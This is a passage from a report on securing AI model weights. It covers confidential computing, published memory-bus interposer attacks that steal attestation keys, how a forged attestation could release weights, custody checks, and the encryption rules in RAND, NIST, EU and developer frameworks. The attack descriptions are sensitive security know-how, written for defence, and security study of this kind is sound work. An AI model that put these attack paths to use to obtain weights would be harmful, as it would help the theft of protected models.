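Outsiders have had difficulty checking any of this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect, and they had to reconstruct how its parts fit together before they could examine its security. A developer can test that the GPU blocks a host's attempt to read its memory, but must largely trust Nvidia about the rest.

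Estimates of the slowdown vary. Jain and colleagues, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, put the latency overhead at roughly 10 to 20 per cent and think this is why most inference still runs without confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid measured a much smaller loss, 3 per cent of serving throughput, on eight B200s. One figure is for latency and the other for throughput, on different hardware, so they don't really conflict. At 3 per cent, the developer in the example would need about three more replicas to compensate, a small expense compared with the hundred million dollars spent training the weights. But Asad and Grunseid also measured a 24 per cent loss in one training set-up, which would make a training run expensive enough that a developer in a race might well leave the protection off.

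### Cheap devices that defeat memory encryption

Two research groups published three attacks on protected memory in the autumn of 2025. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and the equipment for another of the attacks, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros.

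| Attack | Server memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and others) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory; also broke AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The key that certifies Intel attestation, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

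The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. TEE.fail matters more for AI because it targets DDR5, the memory in servers that support Intel's TDX and AMD's newest protections. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that Nvidia's GPU confidential computing relies on a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so an attack on the CPU also breaks GPU attestation.

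The attacks all work because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under a given key, so an observer can see when a value recurs. For some cryptographic operations, that is enough to work out the secret. Older SGX chips for desktop computers mixed in a value that changed with every write, but they protected only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weaker design to the need to protect up to a terabyte of memory.

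The demonstrations targeted attestation keys, signing keys and the secrets of blockchain systems, and none took model weights. In one case, Chuang and colleagues skipped attestation and took a private key directly from a running enclave of the Secret network, which gave them the network's master key. A data key in protected memory is probably exposed to the same kind of attacker, though recovering a symmetric key from ciphertext patterns differs from recovering a signing key.

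An attacker needs physical access to the motherboard, which guards and locked racks make difficult. According to KU Leuven, that access could come through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance, and the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. A technician who already has a reason to open servers would arouse little suspicion.

The chip makers answered that their products do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel did not plan to register the SGX attacks as a vulnerability, and pointed to its 2021 paper that stated the limits of its memory encryption. It recommends an integrity-protection mode on newer Xeon processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).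 According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors, so servers already in data centres will stay vulnerable.

Intel and AMD are right that they had published these limits. But cloud customers often buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the cloud company, which has physical access to the hardware. On this evidence, the technology protects weights much better from the company's remote administrators than from its technicians.

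Some attacks don't need physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the root seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A broker that accepts attestation reports from Milan chips therefore can't assume that a thief had to open a server to forge one. Milan dates from 2021, and the result may not apply to later generations.

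### From a stolen attestation key to the weights

The greatest danger WireTap and TEE.fail pose to weights is the theft of the keys that sign attestation reports. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". The thief can sign a report stating that approved code is running in a protected environment when the code is running on a machine the thief fully controls.

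The key broker accepts that report because the signature is valid, the certificate comes from the chip maker and has not been revoked, the challenge is fresh, and the measurement is on the approved list. The broker then encrypts the data key under the thief's transport key. If the thief already has a leaked backup, he can now read the weights. He may never have entered the developer's data centre, because the stolen signing key can come from any server of an accepted type, including one he bought himself.

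Keeping the firmware up to date does not help. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's key from a machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and current. Requiring a GPU report as well did not stop them, because they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

A developer that replaces account permissions with attestation could therefore become less safe. An attacker needs more than a forged attestation report if the broker also requires the host to authenticate under an authorized account from inside the developer's network. A developer should keep both checks, since doing so adds almost no overhead.

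A stronger remedy is to accept only particular chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: memory is protected, certain code is running, and a trustworthy party has physical custody of the machine. Ordinary attestation verifies the code but doesn't establish who has custody.

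Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds proof of custody. The organisation that runs the servers reads each processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. During attestation, the verifier compares the identifier in that certificate with the one in the chip maker's evidence. A thief with a key from his own server fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to his chip and the organisation never signed a certificate for that chip. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a server, without waiting for the chip maker.

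AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider, and Intel has proposed certificates of ownership for its own platforms. Other designs use a separate security chip. Sakurai argues for TEE Anchor partly because of its speed. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a check, while the separate chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. This difference hardly matters for weights, because a replica in the example loads them once in 90 days. TEE Anchor's wider coverage is more useful, since it works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator.

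Custody checks depend on the endorsed machines being physically safe, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach them. A dishonest technician who spends 45 minutes with one endorsed server might leave with a key that works until someone discovers the theft and revokes it.

### Weights on a customer's own hardware

In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE summarised its purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer." Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the design, which uses attested key release under conditions signed by the model's builder. The builder can withdraw access if the conditions change.

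Withdrawing access can prevent the next release of a key, but a workload that already has the key and the plaintext will stop only if the approved code makes it stop, for instance by checking in with the builder and erasing the weights when permission lapses.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Its public quick-start demonstration, however, runs both the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite has 91 checks, all of which use synthetic certificates, and it skips the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. Passing all 91 checks shows that a developer's software follows the protocol's logic, but the developer still has to test the hardware it plans to use.

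A more serious limit is that a valid signature does not prove the signing key is still inside the chip. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to the published research on physical attacks. The problem is especially relevant here because a customer who runs the model on its own premises has legitimate physical access to the servers, and a certificate of custody would truthfully name that customer as the owner. Intel and AMD exclude attackers with such access from their guarantees. The standard probably does protect a builder from a careless customer, or from an honest one with an intruder on its network. Against a customer prepared to spend $1,000 and open a server, the builder must still rely on its contract and on whatever physical seals and inspections it can negotiate.

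### Scrambling the layout of accelerator memory

Confidential computing leaves plaintext in GPU memory. CloakLM, a software defence by Jain and colleagues, is designed to protect that plaintext from attackers outside the host. It loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across two-megabyte pages, which it can reshuffle while the model runs. It also fills the PCIe link with dummy traffic to slow anyone copying data over it.

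Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Against ordinary serving software, their version of the TunnelS memory-copying attack reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model within about eight hours. With CloakLM running, the attack failed to reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. They could only emulate the attack on the PCIe link, because a real one needs custom hardware. In that test, which targeted a small image classifier, shuffling reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing between two classes.

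The performance overhead is low. Serving speed did not measurably change, a reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. If the thirteen GPUs of an example replica loaded in parallel, start-up would take about a minute and a half longer.

The memory test is encouraging, but the attacker in it only tried to put pages in order by trial and error. The weights were still in plaintext, so a cleverer attacker might match pages by the statistics of the weights inside them. Jain and colleagues accept that determined adversaries may eventually get around the defence. The dummy traffic is a weaker protection. It increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, which is no obstacle when a replica runs for months. CloakLM offers no protection once the host itself is compromised, so it suits a developer that trusts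 its own virtual machine but shares the surrounding hardware with strangers. It also works on older GPUs without a confidential mode.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

RAND lists confidential computing among its measures for SL4. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues find that current accelerators fall short of SL5. They criticise Nvidia's Blackwell because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's protected environment, and because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. TEE.fail shows how these weaknesses combine, since a cheap physical attack on the CPU's memory undermines the evidence used to verify the GPU.

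The draft would make the accelerator a separate security domain. The accelerator would decide which parts of its memory the host may read, and even a host with full privileges could not override it. Weights would be encrypted at their origin, and the accelerator would decrypt them only after blocking the host's access to the relevant memory. It would have to encrypt any data there again before restoring that access. The host's CPU would then handle only ciphertext, so an interposer on its memory could not capture plaintext weights or the data key.

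Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection to cover the compute cores and all memory that holds plaintext, with the option of erasing the contents when a sensor detects an intrusion. Current products usually concentrate this protection on the root of trust. Under the draft, buyers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery to confirm that the isolation holds and the chips reject unsigned firmware.

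One requirement is to stop attacks that use only approved operations. Even if a compromised host cannot run its own code on the accelerator, it might still be able to call permitted operations in an order that moves weights out. Signatures on each operation do not prevent this. The draft describes two possible defenses. The accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also excludes the CPU from the trusted part of the system. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second approach needs no help from chip makers but makes the serving software harder to write.

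Gekker and colleagues report that experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities, and a purpose-built, tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Chip makers need years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to press for them while the chips are still being designed. Thiergart's group aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist by then.

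## What security levels and control catalogues require of encryption

Almost every document that tells AI developers how to secure their weights requires encryption. Few name the attacker that encryption is meant to stop, and most leave out weights in memory. To judge such a requirement, a reader has to find out which attackers it is meant to stop, including which insiders, and whether it covers machines that are computing with the weights.

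### RAND's grades of attacker

RAND's 2024 report first defines five grades of attackers' "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and then sets out defences against them. Each grade describes the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
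|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access | Professional hackers working opportunistically |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies |
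| OC3 (insider) | Fewer resources and less expertise | | Significant access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, one year | $10 million | State resources, including intercepted communications | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

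The same organisation can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer therefore has to judge both how capable a state is and how much that state wants the developer's model.

Each security level is based on a grade of operation, so an SL1 system can probably withstand OC1 operations, an SL2 system OC2 operations, and so on. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that a developer at that level "could plausibly" claim to stop most OC5 operations.

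To decide which defences belong at which level, the researchers listed 38 attack methods and had the experts estimate how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each one, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). The estimates are for attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights.

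According to these scores, attackers will mostly avoid attacking the cipher. An OC3 attacker has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw in the encryption or authentication of the access-control system, but a 60 to 80 per cent chance of bribing or persuading an employee. An OC4 attacker has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting such a flaw, but a more than 80 per cent chance of finding another, less secure copy of the data. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Still, the gaps are wide enough to suggest that a developer should look for extra copies before buying stronger encryption.

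RAND places a defence in the benchmark (its list of suggested measures for a level) at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. A system can therefore meet its level and still be open to an attack with up to a 20 per cent chance of success. If ten independent attempts each had a 20 per cent chance, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, and a state that mounts over 100 operations a year has the resources to repeat them.

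### Encryption at SL1 and SL2

SL1 requires at least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks such as the internet, which RAND labels "best effort". It does not specify where the keys should be kept, so a developer could comply with a key in a configuration file next to the weights. It also permits plaintext on the developer's own network. That is safe only if attackers cannot tap the network, and the taps on Google's private links showed that they can.

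SL2 raises the key length to 256 bits. This makes no practical difference to an attacker with $10,000, because guessing a 128-bit key is already infeasible. Longer keys give a margin against future quantum computers, but the useful changes at SL2 are in how the developer handles keys and copies.

All keys must be in a key management system, and using them must require authentication. RAND says this should give "cryptographic protection beyond just programmatic access control". Server-side encryption that decrypts automatically for everyone with read permission probably doesn't meet this requirement, because file permission is the only barrier. Client-side encryption meets it if the key has separate permissions.

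SL2 also restricts weights to servers, so a researcher may not keep them on a laptop. The developer must either prevent copies that break the rules or search the network for them regularly. That search is the requirement most likely to find forgotten checkpoints. Without it, encrypting the master file gives little protection, because an attacker could steal a forgotten copy instead.

For transfers, SL2 bans plaintext weights on "public or unencrypted channels". Taken literally, the ban covers the PCIe link between host and accelerator and the NVLink connections between GPUs. These normally carry plaintext, so almost every ordinary AI server would fail an audit. RAND probably meant networks, because it introduces confidential computing, the usual way to encrypt those links, only at SL4.

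SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could follow all of SL2's encryption rules and still let any one of several hundred engineers decrypt the model on their own.

### What SL3 adds without a stronger cipher

At SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, RAND asks for restrictions on what people can do with weights once a machine has decrypted them. It does not ask for longer keys or additional encryption of files.

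The developer keeps weights in a few centrally managed places and does not run less secure workloads on machines that hold weights or their keys. Even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly. They have to use an interface that the security team has certified, run their code on a server that tightly limits output, or work on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

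Certifying an interface takes more than checking that it has no "copy" command. In RAND's example, a function returns the weight at a given position, and a program can call it for every position to collect the whole model. A function that runs the model with any user-supplied loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors in training) can also leak the weights. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying their internals give full access, so under SL3 researchers would have to replace them or work in the isolated room.

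RAND suggests allowing up to 100 people to run arbitrary code under an output limit, up to 50 to use the isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Some of the experts wanted the total reduced to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible.

SL3 also includes the rule "No third-party service has access to the weights", which is hard to reconcile with cloud storage. RAND allows clouds at this level if the network is dedicated to sensitive data. Client-side encryption would satisfy the rule for storage, but to run models without confidential computing, the developer would have to rely on the provider's promises or own the machines.

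SL3 also does not protect against some insiders. RAND gives an OC3 attacker little chance of training someone and getting them hired into a sensitive job, but gives an OC4 attacker a 40 to 60 per cent chance and an OC5 attacker more than 80 per cent. Protection against planted employees therefore begins at SL4, where RAND calls for people with direct access to weights to be vetted and monitored about as closely as US nuclear weapons personnel.

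### Confidential computing at SL4

SL4 is the first level that requires technical protection for weights in use, through confidential computing "when available". RAND sets conditions that go well beyond switching on a processor's confidential mode:

- The protected environment must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the environment and stored only there.
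- The environment must run only signed code that has been specified and audited in advance.
- That code may output the model's responses and nothing else.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs failed the physical condition. The cheap attacks on the memory bus showed that processors on sale in 2026 still don't clearly meet it. Confidential GPUs are now ordinary products, so a developer that runs them can truthfully say it uses confidential computing, but that alone doesn't bring it to SL4.

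The condition on keys is also stricter than common practice. In the usual design, all 100 replicas in the example share a data key that came from an outside broker. Under RAND's wording, each environment would create its own key, which would never leave it. The developer would then have to encrypt the weights separately for each environment, and a stolen key would decrypt only one copy. RAND does not explain how the weights would first reach the environment, which is the step where an attacker could use a forged attestation report to obtain them.

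SL4 also requires hardware to limit all data leaving the protected area to a small share of the weights' size per year. RAND suggests 5 per cent but says the figure needs more research. For the example's terabyte, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, enough for 400 four-byte tokens a second. A single replica producing 10,000 tokens a second would produce 25 times that much. A busy commercial service could hardly operate under this limit, so a developer aiming for SL4 would have to argue for a looser one or keep the model for internal use.

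### Isolation and lost keys at SL5

SL5 gives the developer two ways to store weights. One is a network with no outside connection except tightly restricted links for production. Several people must approve any data taken out, which must be encrypted and carried on devices that are easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the model. The total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month, which is as much as RAND's 50 research accounts could take out together. The approvers matter more than the cap, because a thief who got past them could remove a reduced copy of the example's model within three months.

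The other option is a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). An ordinary HSM is a tamper-resistant device that keeps keys inside and uses them on request. RAND's version would hold the weights themselves and run or fine-tune the model without ever releasing them. Plaintext would exist only inside a sealed enclosure, which would close the gap that encryption leaves. RAND knew of no implementation. Its specification mistakenly requires "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels, so a manufacturer would need other guidance on how strong the enclosure should be.

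SL5 bans the recovery of lost keys. A developer can limit the harm from losing one by storing several copies of the weights, each encrypted under an unrelated key, but each additional copy also has to be guarded.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts it consulted broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state stealing in secret. A government that can order a company in its territory to hand over keys is harder to defend against, and no form of encryption in these benchmarks addresses that threat.

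### When encryption counts as a separate layer

SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND defines a layer as independent if it is believed to stay secure "even if all other layers are completely undermined". Testers examine each layer alone, and if one fails, they count it as a failure of the whole system's security.

Encryption often does not meet that definition. Suppose the storage service checks a user's login before delivering the encrypted file, and the KMS checks the same login before decrypting the file's key. An attacker who takes over the login system gets past both checks, so they form one layer. Encrypting the file again does not stop this attacker if the second key is in the same KMS. Controlling the keys through a separate login system with different administrators would make the two checks much closer to independent.

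The number of layers also depends on where the attacker is. Client-side encryption can be a complete layer against an intruder in the storage service, but it doesn't count as one against someone who controls a compute host. A hardware limit on outbound traffic works against the intruder on the host but does nothing about a stolen backup. A developer that lists four layers for the whole system may therefore have only one or two against a particular attacker.

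The independence of security layers matters more than their number. If each layer had a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, two layers would both fail 1 per cent of the time, and eight would all fail once in 100 million times. But if one administrator could disable all eight and had a 1 per cent chance of turning malicious, the chance of all eight failing would be at least 1 per cent.

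### Control sets and designs from 2026

RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published in August 2026, comes much closer to a standard. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. The controls are still meant to defend against organized criminals and insiders, and RAND designed them so that developers can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

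RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that federal agencies and their suppliers already use. An auditor who knows the catalogue can therefore check a developer control by control, which was hard with the broad measures of 2024. A developer that had encrypted every stored file would still have most of the 262 controls left to implement.

To defend against the strongest attackers, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design relies on strict partitioning, data diodes and formally verified protocols between the partitions, meaning protocols mathematically proven to meet their specifications. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so an intruder behind an inward diode cannot send weights back through it, encrypted or not.

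RAND says that developers could build these facilities today with proven technology. This differs sharply from its 2024 verdict on SL5, but the new claim is narrower. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so a company that updates its serving software every week could not use one for its main product. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is about available components and has not yet been tested in a working facility.

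The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers training. It keeps RAND's OC5 attacker and adds attacks on integrity and availability, such as poisoned data and sabotaged research. Its main use case is a laboratory whose models do AI research with almost no human involvement. The company earns more from using the model internally than from selling access. That assumption makes isolation more realistic, because the protected network has no internet connection and serves no public customers.

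Unlike SL2, the draft covers all insiders. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, always in pairs. One of them must also take part in every dual-approval operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this the best approximation of government clearances that a private company can achieve, but they list as an open question whether it is good enough against states. They are also unsure how much assurance a company gets from certifying its own facilities, which the draft allows.

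The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Encryption software can be installed in that time, but shielded buildings and new accelerators take longer. The first version covers only measures that can't be completed in six months, so it has detailed rules for network encryptors and key storage on accelerators but none on the key length for an ordinary weight file. Developers have to use existing government baselines for that.

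### NIST's controls and their blanks

The controls in SP 800-53 apply to any kind of data, and NIST leaves blanks in them for each organisation to fill in. Four controls deal directly with encryption:

- SC-8 protects data in transmission. An enhancement, SC-8(1), requires cryptography to prevent disclosure, detect changes, or both.
- SC-12 covers how an organisation creates, distributes, stores and destroys keys.
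- SC-13 requires the organisation to determine where it uses cryptography and which kinds it uses.
- SC-28 protects data at rest. SC-28(1) requires cryptography for it, and SC-28(3) requires protected storage for the keys.

SC-13 leaves each developer to fill in its uses of cryptography and the type each use requires, so an outsider learns very little from a claim of compliance. One developer could comply by specifying and using validated hardware for every key that opens its weights, and another by specifying and using standard TLS for its website.

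An overlay fills in the blanks in a set of controls for a particular purpose. Thiergart and colleagues choose both options in SC-8(1), preventing disclosure and detecting changes, and apply them to the links between accelerators. In SC-28(3), they choose a hardware-protected key store and require it on the accelerator itself. An ordinary company can satisfy these NIST controls with standard software, but much of today's AI hardware cannot meet them as the overlay completes them.

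None of the four controls protects weights in memory. NIST defines data at rest as data that is neither being processed nor in transit, so SC-28 stops applying when a host loads the model. Other controls in the catalogue restrict who can run programs on that host and keep programs apart, but an organisation that selects only the encryption controls won't have them. The SL5 draft uses one of these other controls, SC-49, to separate the accelerator from the host.

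The controls also don't specify which attackers encryption should stop. Each organisation is supposed to decide that through its own risk assessment, which is reasonable for a catalogue that has to serve hospitals as well as weapons programmes. A certificate of compliance therefore doesn't show whether the encryption was meant to stop a burglar, a cloud administrator or a foreign intelligence service.

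NIST and RAND differ on how to handle lost keys. An enhancement to SC-12 in NIST's high-impact baseline requires that data remain available when users lose their keys, and NIST mentions key escrow (leaving a copy with a trusted party) as a common solution. RAND's SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general programme for cloud services, which builds on that baseline. SL5 includes every SL4 measure but also bans key recovery. A developer could perhaps satisfy both requirements by keeping a second copy of the weights under an unrelated key, but the benchmark doesn't address the conflict.

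NIST is writing overlays for AI systems. The one for using and fine-tuning predictive AI was still an outline in January. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate-impact baseline, which includes encryption at rest and in transit, and NIST asked readers whether that was a sound starting point. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* also builds on NIST's standards and helps organisations select controls according to the risks that AI adds to a system.

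### Government guidance and RAND's control list

Guidance written for a wide audience is shorter and less exact. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the NSA and partner agencies in the US and allied countries, tells organisations to encrypt weights, outputs and logs at rest, to keep the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption", and to use the latest version of TLS in transit. Its advice on storing keys is better than SL1's. For intruders who can request decryption from the HSM, the guidance recommends other measures, including phishing-resistant logins and a way to cut off suspicious users at once.

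It also recommends encrypting weight files in the common safetensors format to protect their confidentiality and integrity. Encryption protects integrity only if it is authenticated. The same passage recommends digital signatures and checksums.

RAND also publishes an AI security tool that lists controls for protecting weights and the threats each control should reduce. Several of the controls call for encryption at rest, in transit, during generation or in hardware. The tool takes these threats from public catalogues, and their descriptions cover kinds of attack, such as "model theft", but don't specify who carries them out or from where.

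Some of the pairings overstate what encryption does. One lists encryption during generation and storage as a way to reduce "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers. An attacker can do that without access to the weight file, so encrypting the file doesn't help. Another lists encryption combined with differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model reveals about any one person's data, as a way to stop attacks that infer the training data. That protection comes from differential privacy, since encryption does nothing against an attacker who only queries the model.

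The list includes regular backups as a defence against theft. Backups help a developer recover from deletion or sabotage, but they cannot undo a theft, and each one is another copy to protect. The list also recommends separating machines that process weights from other systems, but it doesn't mention the plaintext in those machines' memory. A user who ticked every encryption entry could wrongly believe the weights were protected everywhere.

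### The EU code and developers' commitments

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's security measures apply to the most capable models. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders.

For unreleased weights, the code calls for at least 256-bit encryption in storage and transport, with the keys in a security chip. Software may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents without power. This rules out a decrypted working copy on a host's disk, which a rule about "weights at rest" can easily miss. The code also calls for protecting weights in memory with confidential computing "where appropriate". That qualifier gives signatories considerable discretion,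 and they may also replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective.

Developers' policies focus more on attackers than on encryption. The ASL-3 security standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025 covered attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request lasting access to systems that process weights. Encryption does the least to stop these insiders because their work requires decrypted weights. Anthropic mentioned encryption only as one example of access control.

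Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's levels, recommending security in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. SL2 excludes insiders, so a developer that adopts it does not cover them unless it adds its own protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed data encryption as one of several overlapping defences and did not grade attackers as RAND does. All three companies revise these documents often, so a customer or regulator has to check the version in force when a model is released.

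| Document | Encryption required | Attacker named | Weights in memory | Insiders left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | 128-bit, storage and untrusted networks | OC1 | Not covered | All |
| RAND SL2 | 256-bit in storage, keys in a KMS, no plaintext on open channels | OC2 | Not covered | All |
| RAND SL3 | As SL2 | OC3 | Restricted interfaces | Employees planted by states |
| RAND SL4 | Key confined to the protected environment | OC4 | Confidential computing, when available | None named |
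| RAND SL5 | No key recovery; encrypted exports | OC5 | Isolated network or special HSM | None named |
| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | Links between accelerators and between sites; keys in accelerator hardware | OC5 | Isolated from the host, with tamper protection | None, though vetting may fall short |
| NIST SC-8, SC-12, SC-13, SC-28 | Chosen by the organisation | No | Not covered by these controls | Left to the organisation |
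| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | At rest with keys in an HSM; TLS in transit | Not for encryption | Not covered by its encryption advice | Not specified |
| AI security tool (RAND) | At rest, in transit and during generation | Kinds of attack only | Separate systems, no rule on plaintext | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | 256-bit in storage and transport, keys in a security chip | Chosen by the signatory, with a minimum | Decryption only into volatile memory; confidential computing where appropriate | None as a class |
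| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | An example, with no key length | Yes | Access to weights minimised and monitored | Those with lasting access to systems that process weights |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Depends on the level | All at SL2 |

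## How much credit encryption should earn in a security rating

A security rating reduces many defences to a level, a score or a certificate. Encryption is easy to overvalue in such a rating, because a developer can show that a file is encrypted much more easily than it can show that nobody will misuse the account that decrypts it. As a rough check, an assessor can go through the 38 "attack vectors" that RAND lists, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and ask whether encryption would hinder each one.

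### RAND's 38 attack vectors, sorted by what encryption does

The list below groups RAND's attack vectors by how encryption affects them. RAND doesn't group them this way, so the grouping is this report's own judgement, and specialists could reasonably move several entries. It assumes client-side encryption of the main copies, encrypted network links, keys in a KMS and no confidential computing. Encryption "stops" a vector if the attacker gets only ciphertext, and "hinders" it if that holds only under the condition stated for that vector. Encryption does not affect a vector if the attacker can reach a key, an authorized decryption or the plaintext, or doesn't need the weight file.

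| RAND's category | Stops | Hinders, with condition | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | None | None | Flaws with an available patch; flaws not fully patched; single zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor); zero-days at scale |
| Compromising credentials | None | Exposed credentials, if they open storage but not the KMS | Social engineering; password guessing; expanding illegitimate access |
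| Undermining access control | None | None | Flaws in encryption or authentication; deliberate back doors; code flaws; stolen secrets that undermine a protocol |
| Bypassing the main security system | None | Misconfiguration, if decrypting needs a separate permission; extra copies, if encrypted and stored apart from the key; alternative access routes, if they lead only to storage | None |
| AI-specific attacks | None | None | Flaws in machine-learning software; sabotage of its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; model distillation |
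| Access to data or networks | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | None | Digital access to air-gapped networks; side channels |
| Physical access | None | Direct access to systems, if the attacker only removes equipment that is off; devices in other locations, if off and never trusted again; armed break-in, if the attackers only remove equipment that is off | Planted portable devices; evading locks and cameras; penetrating hardware protection; military takeover |
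| Supply chain | None | Vendors with access to information, if they hold only ciphertext | Services and equipment; outside code in the developer's software |
| Human intelligence | None | None | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; candidate placement; organizational leverage; organizationally approved access |
| **Total** | **1** | **8** | **29** |

Most vectors are methods that an attacker could use in more than one place. An intruder with a zero-day could use it on a storage server and get only ciphertext, or on a compute host and get plaintext. The table is based on the assumption that an attacker who can choose his target will choose one that gives him plaintext. With exposed credentials and forgotten backups, however, the attacker can reach only what the developer's mistake has left open. By the same assumption, encryption does not stop bribery, because the attacker can bribe someone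 with access to plaintext. It does reduce the number of people worth bribing, since a storage administrator can sell only ciphertext.

The only entry under "stops" is eavesdropping, but RAND's definition of eavesdropping includes hidden microphones and people listening to conversations, either of which could pick up a password. The table counts only taps on network links as eavesdropping and treats an overheard password as a stolen credential. Under RAND's full definition, encryption stops none of the 38 vectors outright.

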